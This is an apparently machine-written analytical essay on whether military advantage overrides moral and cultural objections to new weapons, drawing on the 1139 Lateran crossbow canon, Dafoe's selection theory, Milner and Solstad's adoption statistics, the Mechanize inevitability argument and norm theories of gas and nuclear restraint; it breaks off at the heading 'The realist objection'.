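# How military technological advantage shapes the adoption or rejection of new weapons

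## The question and the terms it needs

A military technological advantage is the edge a state gains in war from a weapon, or a way of using weapons, that its rivals lack. States have generally sought such advantages and copied them from one another, but they have also rejected some weapons. Many governments have signed treaties against poison gas, germ weapons, landmines and blinding lasers, and no state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Historians and political scientists disagree about why. Some think states give up only weapons they do not much need, while others think moral belief and culture can lead a state to reject a weapon that would help it win. The same disagreement appears in current debates about the military uses of advanced artificial intelligence and about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

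### The church and the crossbow

In April 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a meeting of at least five hundred churchmen in Rome led by Pope Innocent II, issued thirty canons, or rules of church law. The twenty-ninth prohibited using "that murderous art of crossbowmen and archers, which is hateful to God" against Christians and Catholics, in the translation reproduced in EWTN's *History and Text*. The penalty was anathema, a solemn expulsion from the church.

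Modern writers often misreport this rule. *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* (Sukin, Allison and Herzog, 2026) describes it as a ban on crossbows that the council imposed because of the severe injuries they caused, and the Fitzwilliam Museum's *The crossbow in battle* says the church declared the weapon "unfit for Christians". That phrase does not appear in the canon. The canon covers ordinary bows as well as crossbows, and it contains no reason beyond the words "murderous" and "hateful to God". No record of the council's debates survives, so historians have to infer the motive from the canon's context.

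The ban seems to have come more from a wish to limit war among Christians than from horror at one weapon. The same council banned tournaments and ordered a truce from Wednesday evening to Monday morning of every week. Marek (2023), in *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, a study of the ban in medieval church thought, traces the special treatment of missile weapons to an English synod of 1076, which set a separate penance for archers, and to Pope Urban II, who forbade the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097. Marek also gives weight to class, since many of the men who shot these weapons were mercenaries and commoners, and they were dangerous opponents for the knights the church relied on to keep the peace. The moral objection was therefore mixed from the start with an interest in protecting the social order.

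Church lawyers then narrowed the rule. The canon entered the main collection of papal law in 1234, in the book on crimes, and commentators read it as leaving Christians free to shoot at infidels and heretics. They disagreed about wars between Christians. A minority held that the ban applied even in a just war, meaning one that a lawful ruler waged for a proper cause, but most concluded that a just war permitted any weapon. Few kings thought their own wars unjust, so with this exception the rule had little effect. One jurist held that the penalty applied only when a judge pronounced it.

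Commanders seem to have paid even less attention. In *The Age of Chivalry*, Stacey writes that the twelfth-century bans "were entirely ignored by practicing soldiers" and also by the papacy, which hired hundreds of crossbowmen for its wars against the emperor Frederick II. Philip IV of France ordered the purchase of 2,000 crossbows for a single war in 1295. The historian David Bachrach found records of more than 564,000 crossbow bolts sent to English troops in Wales between 1282 and 1284, according to *English government bought many millions of crossbow bolts during thirteenth century* (2013). He put bolt purchases for Edward I's wars against the Welsh and the Scots, who were also Christians, at well over a million.

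Conrad III of Germany may have obeyed the canon. He was the best candidate other users could find when Semaphore asked on the forum History Stack Exchange whether anyone had taken it seriously. According to a 1961 magazine article on unilateral disarmament, he kept crossbows out of his armies for thirteen years while trying and failing to persuade other rulers to do the same. The evidence is thin, and it concerns only crossbows, although the canon covered bows too. A passage from Matthew Strickland's book *War and Chivalry*, quoted in the same discussion, gives the usual explanation that other commanders disregarded the ban because the weapons worked.

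The case is a less severe test of moral restraint than it looks. The prohibition was weak because it relied on a spiritual penalty to which lawyers had attached conditions. It also exempted the crusades, so any ruler could lawfully keep crossbowmen trained and equipped. The council was also trying to take away weapons that armies already had, which is harder than stopping a weapon before soldiers come to depend on it. Still, the church had more moral authority than any other body in western Europe, and its own head kept paying crossbowmen after it had condemned their useful weapon. By the fourteenth century, when gunpowder reached European battlefields, the church had, in Stacey's account, stopped trying to distinguish between weapons.

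### What the question asks

The question is whether a large enough military advantage overrides cultural and moral objections to a weapon, and if so, whether it does so always, usually or only under certain conditions. A moral objection is a belief that it is wrong to use the weapon on a human being. A cultural objection is a belief that people like us should not use the weapon, or that it threatens a way of life. The knights' contempt for commoners who killed from a distance was a cultural objection.

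The three versions of the claim need different evidence. A single counter-example refutes "always", which is why scholars have argued so much over a few famous candidates, such as Japan's supposed abandonment of firearms in the seventeenth century. "Usually" requires a count of cases, which is hard to do accurately because the weapons that states adopted have left far more traces than those that officials considered and dropped. "Only under certain conditions" is empty unless the conditions are fixed before anyone looks at how the cases turned out.

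Rejection means a decision not to develop, possess or use a weapon that the state could have had. A kingdom that lacked the iron, money or craftsmen to make guns did not reject them. Not every rejection is a matter of conscience. Marek mentions that Charles VI of France ordered his subjects in 1384 to practise with bow and crossbow in their free time, and that the order soon lapsed once the authorities saw how strong these organised groups could become. Schneier, in *Security Trade-offs in the Longbow vs. Crossbow Decision*, likewise connects the choice between those two weapons with a country's political stability. A ruler may pass up military strength because he fears his own people more than his neighbours, so a historian who finds a weapon missing from an army should check for that motive before attributing its absence to morality.

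Moral reasons can also favour adopting a weapon. Pfaff (2020) argues in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* that a state owes its citizens protection, so leaving them exposed to a less scrupulous enemy is a moral failure. But he also argues that a state that lets necessity override its commitments weakens the rules that protect it too. The duty to protect citizens explains why officials who abandon a scruple seldom feel that they have abandoned morality, and why pressure from a rival can change what they think is right.

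### Four steps, each of which a state can refuse

"Having" a weapon covers four separate steps. A state develops a weapon when it turns an idea into a working design, and possesses the weapon when it builds or buys a stock. It deploys, or adopts, the weapon when it issues large numbers to its forces and trains them to fight with it. It uses the weapon when its forces fire it at an enemy.

States have stopped at each of these points:

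- Sweden ran a nuclear weapons programme after the Second World War and closed it before building a bomb.
- Many states whose chemical industries could produce nerve gas own none, having joined the treaty that bans it.
- The United States built neutron warheads, which kill chiefly by radiation, in the 1980s, but never stationed them in Europe, the front for which it had designed them.
- The nuclear powers have kept warheads ready for decades without exploding one in war since 1945.

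Whether a weapon counts as adopted or rejected often depends on which step one looks at. Nuclear weapons are a clear case of adoption if judged by possession, but a striking case of refusal if judged by use. Sukin, Allison and Herzog remark that some of the most powerful arms in the American arsenal are politically the hardest to employ. The Lateran canon concerned only use, and only against some enemies. Pfaff similarly distinguishes the norms that govern how soldiers employ a technology from those that govern whether a state should acquire it.

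The steps also differ in how easily a state can reverse its decision. A government that has a weapon but has promised not to use it can break that promise quickly, while one that never developed the weapon may need years to catch up. Refusal at an early step is therefore more convincing to a rival, but also more dangerous for the state that refuses if the rival cheats.

### What counts as an advantage

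A weapon's military advantage is what it adds beyond the best alternative, minus what the enemy can offset by defending against it or using a similar weapon. The advantage therefore changes with the available alternatives and the enemy's response.

A substitute is another weapon or method that does nearly the same job at similar cost. Where one exists, giving up the original sacrifices little. The crossbow pierced armour, was fairly cheap, and could be learned quickly. Yet by the battle of Crécy in 1346 the English had turned to the longbow, while the French side fielded Genoese crossbowmen. An English king of that period could have renounced the crossbow with little military loss, and would have deserved no admiration for it. The council of 1139 condemned archers together with crossbowmen, so rulers could not comply by simply switching to bows. This made its demand much harder to meet than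 the popular version of the story suggests.

A countermeasure makes a weapon less deadly. Armourers may have developed the great helm and plate armour partly in response to the crossbow, according to an article on the website Weapons and Warfare, though that is a weak source. Retaliation leaves the weapon as deadly as before but makes the first user suffer from it too, so a weapon that would win a war against a helpless enemy may be worth very little against one who also has it.

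It is hard to judge in advance how much military advantage a new weapon will bring. Before the First World War the submarine was too slow and lightly armoured to be a good match for large warships, and British defensive measures worked so well that, as Pfaff recounts, German submarines did not sink a single British dreadnought, the largest type of battleship. But the same submarines did so much damage to unarmed merchant ships that the admiral behind those measures lost his post. Their advantage lay in these attacks on merchant shipping, which broke the law of the time. Governments that accept or refuse a new weapon in peacetime rely on an estimate of its advantage, and a refusal based on a low estimate is little evidence of their principles.

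A decisive advantage is one so large that a rival without the weapon or a counter to it would probably lose a major war. Few weapons have met that standard on their own. Trevor Dupuy, an American soldier and military historian, reached this conclusion in a 1964 study for the US Army, which he summarised in *The Evolution of Weapons and Warfare* (1980). *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare*, by Shawn Woodford of The Dupuy Institute, summarises the argument. Weapons have grown steadily more lethal, and much faster since the middle of the nineteenth century, yet the share of an army that falls on an average day of battle has declined since about 1600, with some exceptions in the nineteenth century. Dupuy attributed this decline to changes in how soldiers fought. He concluded that no new weapon had altered the conduct of war or the balance of power until an army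 built it into a tactical system that exploited it and combined it with other arms. He made one exception, for strategic nuclear weapons, and added that no war had yet tested their full significance.

Dupuy counted only six occasions on which weapons and tactics fitted so well that an army won decisively with few losses. They run from Alexander the Great's Macedonians to the German armoured offensives of about 1940, and include the English system of Edward I, Edward III and Henry V, built around the massed archery that the council had condemned two centuries before Crécy. The list is open to criticism because Dupuy recognised a good fit largely by the victories that followed, which makes the link between fit and victory partly true by definition. Woodford regards the German system as a development of First World War methods that opponents were already working out, and estimates that it gave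 Germany an advantage for perhaps two years.

Even so, if the advantage comes from a weapon together with its tactics, a state that rejects a new weapon in its first years gives up little and may have time to reconsider. Refusal does more harm later, when a rival has learned to fight with the weapon. Dupuy still warned that a leader who neglects military technology puts his country in peril.

The claim that states adopt decisive weapons cannot be tested if researchers judge a weapon decisive because states adopted it. Every adopted weapon then confirms the claim, and every rejected one counts as never having been decisive. A test therefore has to estimate a weapon's advantage from evidence other than its adoption, such as what commanders expected at the time, how the weapon performed in trials and battles, and what happened to armies that faced it without an effective counter.

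### Three answers

Scholars have given three main answers. The first is that competition forces adoption, because states without a decisive weapon either adopt it for fear of losing or lose wars to states that have it. The second is that norms and culture can prevent adoption, so people who share a belief that a weapon is wrong or dishonourable may reject it even when it would serve them well. The third is that restraint is a bargain, in which each side holds a weapon back as long as its rivals do the same and it can detect cheating.

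The three views differ most about a state whose rival no longer refrains from using the weapon. Under the first and third views, the state will soon adopt it too, though for different reasons. It might still refuse only under the second. If the story about Conrad III is true, he refused to use crossbows for thirteen years while his neighbours kept using them, and his soldiers were using them again by 1152, the year he died.

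## The view that competition forces states to adopt decisive weapons

People who hold this view usually accept that a government can turn a weapon down. But they argue that a state that refuses a decisive weapon while its rivals adopt it becomes easier to defeat and threaten. Sooner or later it loses a war, makes concessions or changes its mind, so the weapon spreads even if the state's moral objection is sincere.

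### Dafoe's theory

The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed this argument into a theory in a 2015 article on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Most scholars use the phrase to dismiss a claim. The usual alternative is constructivism, which holds that the interests and beliefs of particular groups decide which technologies succeed. Dafoe argued that both can be right, depending mainly on the scale of analysis. He called his explanation of the large-scale pattern military–economic adaptationism.

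The theory starts from the fact that societies differ in their technology and in the institutions that go with it, such as taxes, armies and firms. Some of these combinations yield more wealth and military strength than others. Societies also compete, and the weaker ones either lose land, trade or independence, or copy the stronger ones to avoid those losses. Over time, most of the societies that remain have the stronger combinations, even if nobody intended this.

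Competition therefore selects whole ways of organising a society for power, of which a weapon is one part. It selects for what is good for people only where that also makes a society stronger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans might slowly lose influence to AI systems, quotes a harsh version of this point from a 2024 work by MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory".

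The theory applies to many states over long periods and is of little use for predicting any single decision. An insurer can predict roughly how many houses in a city will burn next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, whether a particular king buys cannon depends on his advisers, debts and luck, and he may refuse for decades if no enemy attacks. Across dozens of kingdoms over several centuries, enemies do attack, and individual kings' reasons matter less to the overall result.

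Dafoe's theory leaves much to social choice. People can make uncompetitive choices locally and for a time, and little stops them from keeping those choices where military and economic competition is weak. When two designs are equally powerful, competition does not favor either. Dafoe also treated his theory as one case of a more general one, sociotechnical selectionism, in which some process always selects among technologies and the practices around them. The range of outcomes is narrow if that process is war and trade, but constructivism gives the better account if it is customers' tastes or a profession's values. Dafoe hoped that a clearer view of these limits would help people shape technology.

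### Copying and defeat

States can end up with the same weapon because those without it were conquered, or because they copied it in time. The American theorist Kenneth Waltz stressed copying in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that no world government protects states from one another, so each has to look after itself. States therefore imitate the military innovations of the most capable country and grow more alike. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the main continental powers copied its general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned wars in advance. So did Japan, which had never fought Prussia. Britain and the United States did not, and Waltz argued that this was because they stood outside the immediate arena of competition.

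That explanation is reasonable, but it also shows how easily the theory can explain away exceptions. It can attribute copying to competitive pressure and treat any state that does not copy as outside the competition. The explanation counts as evidence only if someone can tell beforehand which states are competing.

T. Greer, who writes the blog The Scholar's Stage, argues that war spread strong government by eliminating the states that lacked it, much as a snowy landscape leaves more white hares alive without turning any hare white. Greer compares China's Warring States period (471–221 BC), Japan's Sengoku period (1467–1603) and early modern Europe (1453–1816). Each began with hundreds of small political units in the ruins of a larger empire and ended with far fewer states, which had large bureaucracies and armies of massed infantry in place of small aristocratic forces. Many historians say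 that the pressure of war caused rulers to make these changes. Greer objects that rulers often made them in peacetime, for economic or legal reasons, and that plenty of countries have suffered terrible wars and stayed weak.

One reader of the post asked which states competition had eliminated, and could think of only one clear European case, Poland-Lithuania, which its neighbours partitioned. Replies added the Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading cities that gave way to territorial states, and the religious leagues of Sengoku Japan. Another reader doubted that the political units were separate enough to compete, since the princes of the Holy Roman Empire paid taxes to one emperor and helped defend the empire. Greer accepted that the theory needs a better definition of a political unit, and had already admitted that the European part rests heavily on one book whose conclusions other scholars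 now dispute. The comparison covers governments and armies as a whole, so it supports the general mechanism more than any claim about a particular weapon.

The historian William McNeill attributed the rapid growth of technology since about 1500 to military rivalry and market competition working together, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Precis* (2016) of his book *The Pursuit of Power*. Earlier rulers had mostly raised armies by command, taking part of the harvest to feed their warriors. In fifteenth-century Italy, rival city-states hired bands of mercenaries, and competition quickly improved the way they fought. Cannon might then have allowed one ruler to conquer Europe, but defenders discovered that earthen walls could absorb cannon balls, and the continent stayed divided. As a result, no ruler could crush a new idea everywhere. In China, market forces had begun to emerge in the eleventh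 century, but the central government later used its power to undermine them.

McNeill also argues that armies became conservative when they faced no intense competition and had not recently lost a war. A ruler with no serious rival could therefore neglect new weapons at little risk, as Dafoe's theory would predict.

### How strong the pressure is

The argument that competition forces states to adopt decisive weapons depends on how often major wars occur. Suppose a state that refuses a decisive weapon would lose a major war with probability 0.8, and that losing would end its independence. If the probability of a major war is 0.1 per decade, the state falls in any given decade with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and its chance of surviving a century is 0.92^10, or about 0.43. If the probability of a major war is 0.01 per decade, the chance of falling in a decade is 0.008, and the chance of surviving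 a century is 0.992^10, or about 0.92.

These figures overstate the risk added by refusing the weapon, because states that have it lose wars too. Suppose a state with the weapon has an even chance against its rival. The weapon then lowers the probability of losing a war from 0.8 to 0.5. The extra risk from refusing is this difference of 0.3 multiplied by the frequency of war.

| | War with probability 0.1 a decade | War with probability 0.01 a decade |
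|---|---|---|
| Extra risk per decade from refusing | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Chance that a state without the weapon survives a century | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Chance that a state with the weapon survives a century | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Share of surviving states with the weapon after five centuries, if half had it at the start | 83% | 54% |

Where war is common, refusing a decisive weapon lowers a state's chance of lasting a century by about 16 percentage points, and after five centuries states with the weapon outnumber those without it by about five to one. Where war is rare, refusing the same weapon lowers that chance by about 3 points, and the proportion of states that have it hardly changes over five centuries. A weapon with a tenth of the advantage would create the same pressure to adopt it if wars were ten times as frequent. A claim that a weapon is too powerful to refuse therefore needs an estimate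 of how often the state is likely to fight.

The calculation is crude because it treats every defeat as fatal, when a state that loses a major war often gives up territory or money but survives. If only one defeat in four were fatal, the 0.43 in the table would become 0.82. Conquerors have seldom wiped out states since 1945, so selection by conquest is probably weak today. However, the calculation may understate selection because it also treats the frequency of war as fixed, and a visibly weak state may be attacked more often.

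States can also copy weapons much faster than the table suggests, since leaders act on their own estimates of the danger. A frightened government may adopt a weapon even when war is unlikely, and a confident one may wait too long. If conquest is now rare, the argument that competition forces adoption depends mostly on leaders' fear.

### A statistical test

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad tested whether states adopt technology faster when competition between them is stronger. They studied twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Milner is a political scientist at Princeton, and Solstad was a data journalist at The Economist.

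Milner and Solstad observe that most countries get most of their technology from abroad, and that industries which stand to lose from it lobby against it. Leaders tend to give in to this lobbying when the outside world seems calm, but they override it when they fear attack or coercion. Milner and Solstad quote Joseph Stalin, who said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up: "Either we do it, or we shall go under."

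In their mathematical model, a government weighs what firms and consumers offer it against the risk of losing a dispute with another country. The pressure on the government is τ = p/γ, where p is the probability of a dispute and γ measures how widely countries differ in strength. When countries are close in strength, there are more disputes that either side might win, so a little extra technology is worth more. Government support for new technology rises with τ. This is close to the calculation above, with the probability of a dispute in place of the frequency of war.

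Milner and Solstad measured competition by how concentrated power was among states. They took each state's share π of six resources: total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel, and energy use. The index for a year with n states is √[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]. It is 0 if all states are equally strong and 1 if one state has all the resources, and in practice it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. A lower figure means more states are serious contenders. They measured the speed of adoption by the yearly change in the number of units per person, on a logarithmic scale, and dropped each technology once the leading country began to abandon it.

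The main regression used 82,567 observations, each for one technology in one country in one year, and controlled for war, civil war and type of government. When concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the expected growth in use rose from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year, about 31 per cent faster. In a separate analysis of 188 yearly world averages, concentration alone accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the pace of adoption. A Granger test found that past changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, while the reverse did not hold. This test establishes an order in time but cannot by itself prove a cause.

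Sweden's railways illustrate the mechanism. The Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and private schemes had failed. Some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, more than a thousand miles away, the parliament agreed to large public investment. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. The military value of railways had been well known for years, so the change came from a new sense of danger. In the early 1870s the government spent almost 15 per cent of its revenue on building railways.

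This is good evidence that rivalry speeds up the spread of useful technology, but only indirect evidence about weapons, because nearly all twenty technologies are civilian. When Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which they assumed were of little use against a foreign rival, the effect grew by about 20 per cent. That fits the theory, although two technologies are a small basis for it. The opponents of railways were also defending money and status more than conscience, so their defeat is weak evidence of how a deeply held moral objection would fare.

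Another weakness is that hundreds of observations each year share the same figure for concentration, which made only a few large swings in two centuries. Milner and Solstad found the same result with many other measures and samples, including some that left out iron, steel and energy, but there has been only one international system to observe. They also studied how fast countries adopted technologies, and a state that delays for thirty years is different from one that refuses for good.

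### The strong version

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go much further than Dafoe. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose. They apply this argument to AI that replaces human workers, and they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

Part of the evidence for this view is that inventors often reach the same idea independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern process for making aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Such cases suggest that stopping one inventor seldom stops an invention, but they do not show that a government must adopt it.

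The essay argues that a society can restrict a technology if it has a substitute that is about as good and nearly as cheap. The United States, for example, could limit nuclear power because it had coal, oil and gas. But the essay concludes that efforts to prevent a technology's development will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", though people may delay or regulate it. Its leading example is nuclear weapons, which several countries built and kept despite international efforts to limit them, although many more countries never built any. The other examples are Catholic monarchies' attempts to control the printing press in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years as the software spread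 over the internet.

Most of these examples involve governments that failed to keep a technology from others, which is hard when a design is easy to copy. Britain used its own machines and wanted to keep them from foreigners. The American government used strong encryption and wanted to stop others from having it. The monarchies feared what their subjects would print. None of these governments tried to give up a powerful technology and found that its rivals made this impossible. Only nuclear weapons come close to that situation.

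Barnett and his co-founders treat human cloning as an apparent exception. They estimate that scientists have been able to do it for about a generation, yet nobody has developed it. They argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country a meaningful competitive advantage, so its absence is weak evidence about technologies that give an immediate one. Here they fairly apply their rule, which covers only quick advantages. But this also means that cloning cannot support the rule, and that the rule makes no predictions about weapons whose advantages come slowly.

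The essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Its writers have a commercial interest in persuading skilled people that refusing to do the work would change nothing. This interest is a reason to check their examples carefully, but it does not make their argument wrong.

### Can anyone prove it wrong?

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* answers the essay point by point. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. Drago has a stake in the debate because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to work for individual people and would gain if talented engineers chose that path.

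Drago mainly objects that the position cannot be falsified, because its supporters judge a technology's advantage by whether societies developed it. Drago also points out that the essay starts with a claim about technologies in general and then narrows it to those with overwhelming advantages.

Some of Drago's counter-examples are weaker. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, although people could have pushed carts. This refutes the idea that every useful technology appears as soon as it can, but not Dafoe's theory, because the Aztecs' neighbours had no carts either. Drago also writes that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states because they lacked the kind of competition that produced states elsewhere, which is close to what Dafoe's theory implies.

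Renewable energy is a better example of how a society can sometimes create a substitute that makes a dangerous technology easier to give up. Governments and investors paid for it for years before it could compete, and it is now about as cheap as fossil fuel. A military substitute would have to work against an enemy, which is a harder test than price.

A defender can answer the charge that this view is unfalsifiable by measuring a weapon's advantage without knowing who adopted it. A researcher would list weapons by the date they first worked and collect what officers and officials knew then about each one's performance, best substitute and likely countermeasures. Judges who did not know which states went on to adopt each weapon would rate its advantage from these records. The researcher would estimate each state's risk of war separately, perhaps from recent disputes and from its neighbours'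 military spending, a measure Milner and Solstad also used. Multiplying the two estimates would give a prediction of adoption within a period fixed beforehand, such as twenty years. States that lacked the money or organisation to use the weapon, which together make up what Michael Horowitz calls adoption capacity, would not count as having refused it.

The ratings would contain errors. Early trials may miss much of a weapon's value because, according to Dupuy, as quoted by the Dupuy Institute, that value depends on tactics that armies work out later. A defender of the view can allow for such errors in general, but raising a particular weapon's rating after learning that states adopted it would bring back the original problem.

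States can also adopt weapons for reasons unrelated to rivals. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on gradual scenarios in debates about AI risk, describes how the success of the Manhattan Project helped create a lasting alliance of government and business that spent heavily on military science. It cites Alex Roland, who argues in *War and Technology* (2016) that military technologies are not inevitable and that people can resist the forces behind them. If arms makers and research agencies push for new weapons whether or not a threat exists, adoption alone is poor evidence of foreign pressure. Supporting the competition view requires showing that states adopted weapons sooner when the danger was greater.

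Different evidence would refute each version of the claim. The Mechanize essay says that somebody will develop any technology with a quick and overwhelming advantage, so one state's refusal would not refute it. It would fail if judges rated a weapon as overwhelming and no capable state developed it. Waltz's argument would be in doubt if several states that faced armed rivals and could afford a decisive weapon went without it for decades. Dafoe's theory allows for such states, and would fail only if, over long periods of serious competition, they lasted as long and kept as much power as the states that adopted the weapon.

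## The view that norms and culture can hold back useful weapons

A norm is a shared expectation about how people ought to behave. The view that norms and culture can hold back a useful weapon has a mild version and a strong one. In the mild version, disapproval is one more drawback of using the weapon. Dafoe and Waltz could accept that, since a large enough advantage would still outweigh the drawback.

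The strong version of this view holds that moral beliefs can shrink the military advantage that would otherwise outweigh them. Beliefs about a weapon affect whether officers train with it, whether engineers develop an alternative, and whether anyone proposes it at a meeting. By the time war comes, a weapon that people have long thought shameful may be less useful because nobody has prepared to use it. The competition view, by contrast, assumes that leaders first measure a weapon's advantage and then decide whether their scruples are worth the loss.

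Political scientists have developed different parts of this argument. Richard Price wrote about poison gas, Nina Tannenwald about nuclear weapons, and Jeffrey Legro about the habits of armed services.

### Price on the stigma of gas

Price (2013) points out in *The World's Red Line* that a gas attack in Syria in August 2013 prompted the United States to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. In *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), Price and Tannenwald reject the two usual explanations for the special status of gas, its cruelty and its poor military value.

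Gas is not obviously crueler than other weapons. When Germany began using chlorine in the First World War, it argued that gas was no worse than shattering soldiers with artillery. During the American debate over the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using gas in war, Senator David Reed complained that the treaty would force American troops to bayonet or blow up enemies whom they could have blinded for an hour and disarmed. Experts never agreed on the military value of gas, but military staffs judged it useful on many occasions.

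Price instead uses genealogy, a method he takes from the philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. It traces how a moral category came into being, including the accidents that shaped it. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, although nobody had yet developed one. The delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. After the First World War, chemical firms that wanted tariffs and gas-warfare departments that feared closure publicised exaggerated accounts of what gas would do in the next war. Their opponents repeated these accounts, and the campaign ended up strengthening the demand for a ban.

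At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a ban on the first use of gas, although a subcommittee of experts had unanimously advised treating it like any other weapon. The delegates again thought they were conceding little, because they believed they were repeating an old rule. The Washington treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol. Price and Tannenwald think that governments would probably not have agreed to these later bans without the declaration of 1899.

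The stigma also drew on the idea of a "civilized" nation. The Hague declaration bound its members only in wars with one another, much as the Lateran canon had protected only Christians. Italy excused its gas attacks in Ethiopia in 1935–36 by arguing that the Ethiopians did not deserve to be ranked as a civilized nation. The norm therefore restrained the use of gas in some wars while making it easier to excuse in others.

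If Price is right, the records should show officials treating gas as a separate category even when they discuss weapons that do as much harm. Those who use gas should also shift over time from defending it as humane to denying that they used it. Iraq admitted to using gas only in the last year of its war with Iran in the 1980s, and even then its leaders said they supported the general rule against it. In Syria both sides denied using it, and Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the outcry had reinforced the norm.

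Private discussions are better evidence than public denials, which a government may issue merely to avoid punishment. Arms Control Association (2015) describes a meeting on 29 May 1945 at which General George Marshall, the US Army chief of staff, hoped to use gas against Japan. President Roosevelt had publicly pledged not to use it first. The two civilian officials present, Henry Stimson and John McCloy, showed no interest and seemed uneasy. Marshall thought gas would help, so doubts about its usefulness don't fully explain the reluctance to use it. But the officials' unease could have come from moral disgust, loyalty to Roosevelt's pledge, or the expectation that an atomic bomb would soon be ready.

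Price's argument would be much weaker if staff papers consistently showed officers rejecting gas for the reasons they might reject any shell, such as wind, weight and cost, or if governments began to use gas openly and others did not object. The early history fits the realist view quite well, because states accepted the ban when they thought they were giving up nothing and broke it within sixteen years. Price's more interesting claim is that a promise that required little sacrifice can become hard to break once people have repeated it for decades. This cannot be tested directly, because no one can observe how the 1920s would have gone without the Hague declaration.

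### Tannenwald on what leaders consider

Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that a growing taboo helps explain why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. She claims that the overall pattern cannot be explained without the taboo, but not that it is the only reason or even that it explains most of the record.

She distinguishes several effects of a norm. A regulative effect restrains leaders by making it politically or morally harder to do something they might otherwise do. A constitutive effect shapes the categories in which people think. For example, the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" puts a small nuclear warhead in a different class from a large conventional bomb, regardless of the damage each does. In time, refusing to use such weapons becomes part of what leaders mean by a civilized country, so using them would contradict their idea of their own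 state.

These effects leave different evidence in documents. Leaders who cared only about material factors would discuss retaliation, escalation, the number of bombs available, suitable targets and the alternatives in their papers. If a taboo constrained leaders who did not share it, they would also complain about it. In 1953 President Eisenhower told his own advisers that the "tabu" on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed". He had no reason to invent in private a constraint that he disliked. Leaders who held the taboo themselves would say that using the weapon was wrong. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff during the 1991 Gulf War, reportedly said of tactical nuclear weapons, "we just don't do things like that."

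Tannenwald's most useful measure is which side bears the burden of proof. In 1945 the few officials who doubted that the United States should drop the atomic bomb on Japan had to make the case against it. By the 1960s Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, found that officials would hardly listen to a case for using small nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Historians can trace this shift in minutes and memoirs without guessing at anyone's motives.

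Under this theory, a moderately strong taboo produces a lot of talk about the taboo, but a very strong one produces silence, because no one thinks of raising the subject. Officials would also be silent if they thought the weapon had no military use. Silence is therefore evidence for a taboo only if earlier records show the subject being contested, or if someone like Cohen tried to raise it and was refused for reasons unrelated to the weapon's effects.

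Tannenwald's argument would be weaker if records of frank discussions showed leaders weighing nuclear use in detail, never mentioning a norm and deciding on military grounds alone. A leader who used the weapon and suffered no political consequences would be even stronger evidence against it. Tannenwald admits that her records come from a single country, and that norms may be more likely to restrain an open democracy than a dictatorship.

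### Legro on military culture

In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), Jeffrey Legro asks why governments in the same war kept some rules and broke others. Britain and Germany began the Second World War with some restraints on submarine attacks against merchant ships, the bombing of cities and the use of gas. They considered all three forms of warfare militarily significant. The restraints on submarines collapsed soon after fighting began, those on bombing lasted somewhat longer, and neither side used gas on the battlefield. The general pressure of war cannot explain these differences, because it affected all three.

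Legro's explanation is organisational culture, meaning a service's settled beliefs about how it ought to fight. Accidents and unplanned violations occurred with all three kinds of weapon. A navy or air force that had built its plans around a weapon tended to treat an incident as a reason to remove the restriction, while one that saw the weapon as foreign to its way of fighting tended to let the incident pass. The explanation doesn't depend on moral disgust, since officers may keep or break a humane rule out of professional habit.

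The relevant evidence is in peacetime manuals, exercises, budgets and promotions, and then in the staff's reaction to the first violation. Most of it exists before anyone knows whether the rule will hold, so Legro is less open than the other two to the criticism of explaining results after the fact. His theory would fail if a service devoted to a weapon obeyed a ban on it for years when using it would have helped, or if a service that despised a weapon adopted it as soon as the enemy gained from it.

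Culture may also reflect a sensible judgment of a country's strategic position. Britain depended on merchant shipping, so its admirals had good reason to dislike a weapon that sank merchant ships. To show that culture has an independent effect, a researcher needs cases in which a service's beliefs conflicted with its country's interests.

Price and Legro can both be right about gas. Military organisations were poorly prepared to use it in the Second World War, but Price and Tannenwald argue that legal and moral opposition had already helped to keep it from becoming a standard weapon.

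### The realist objection

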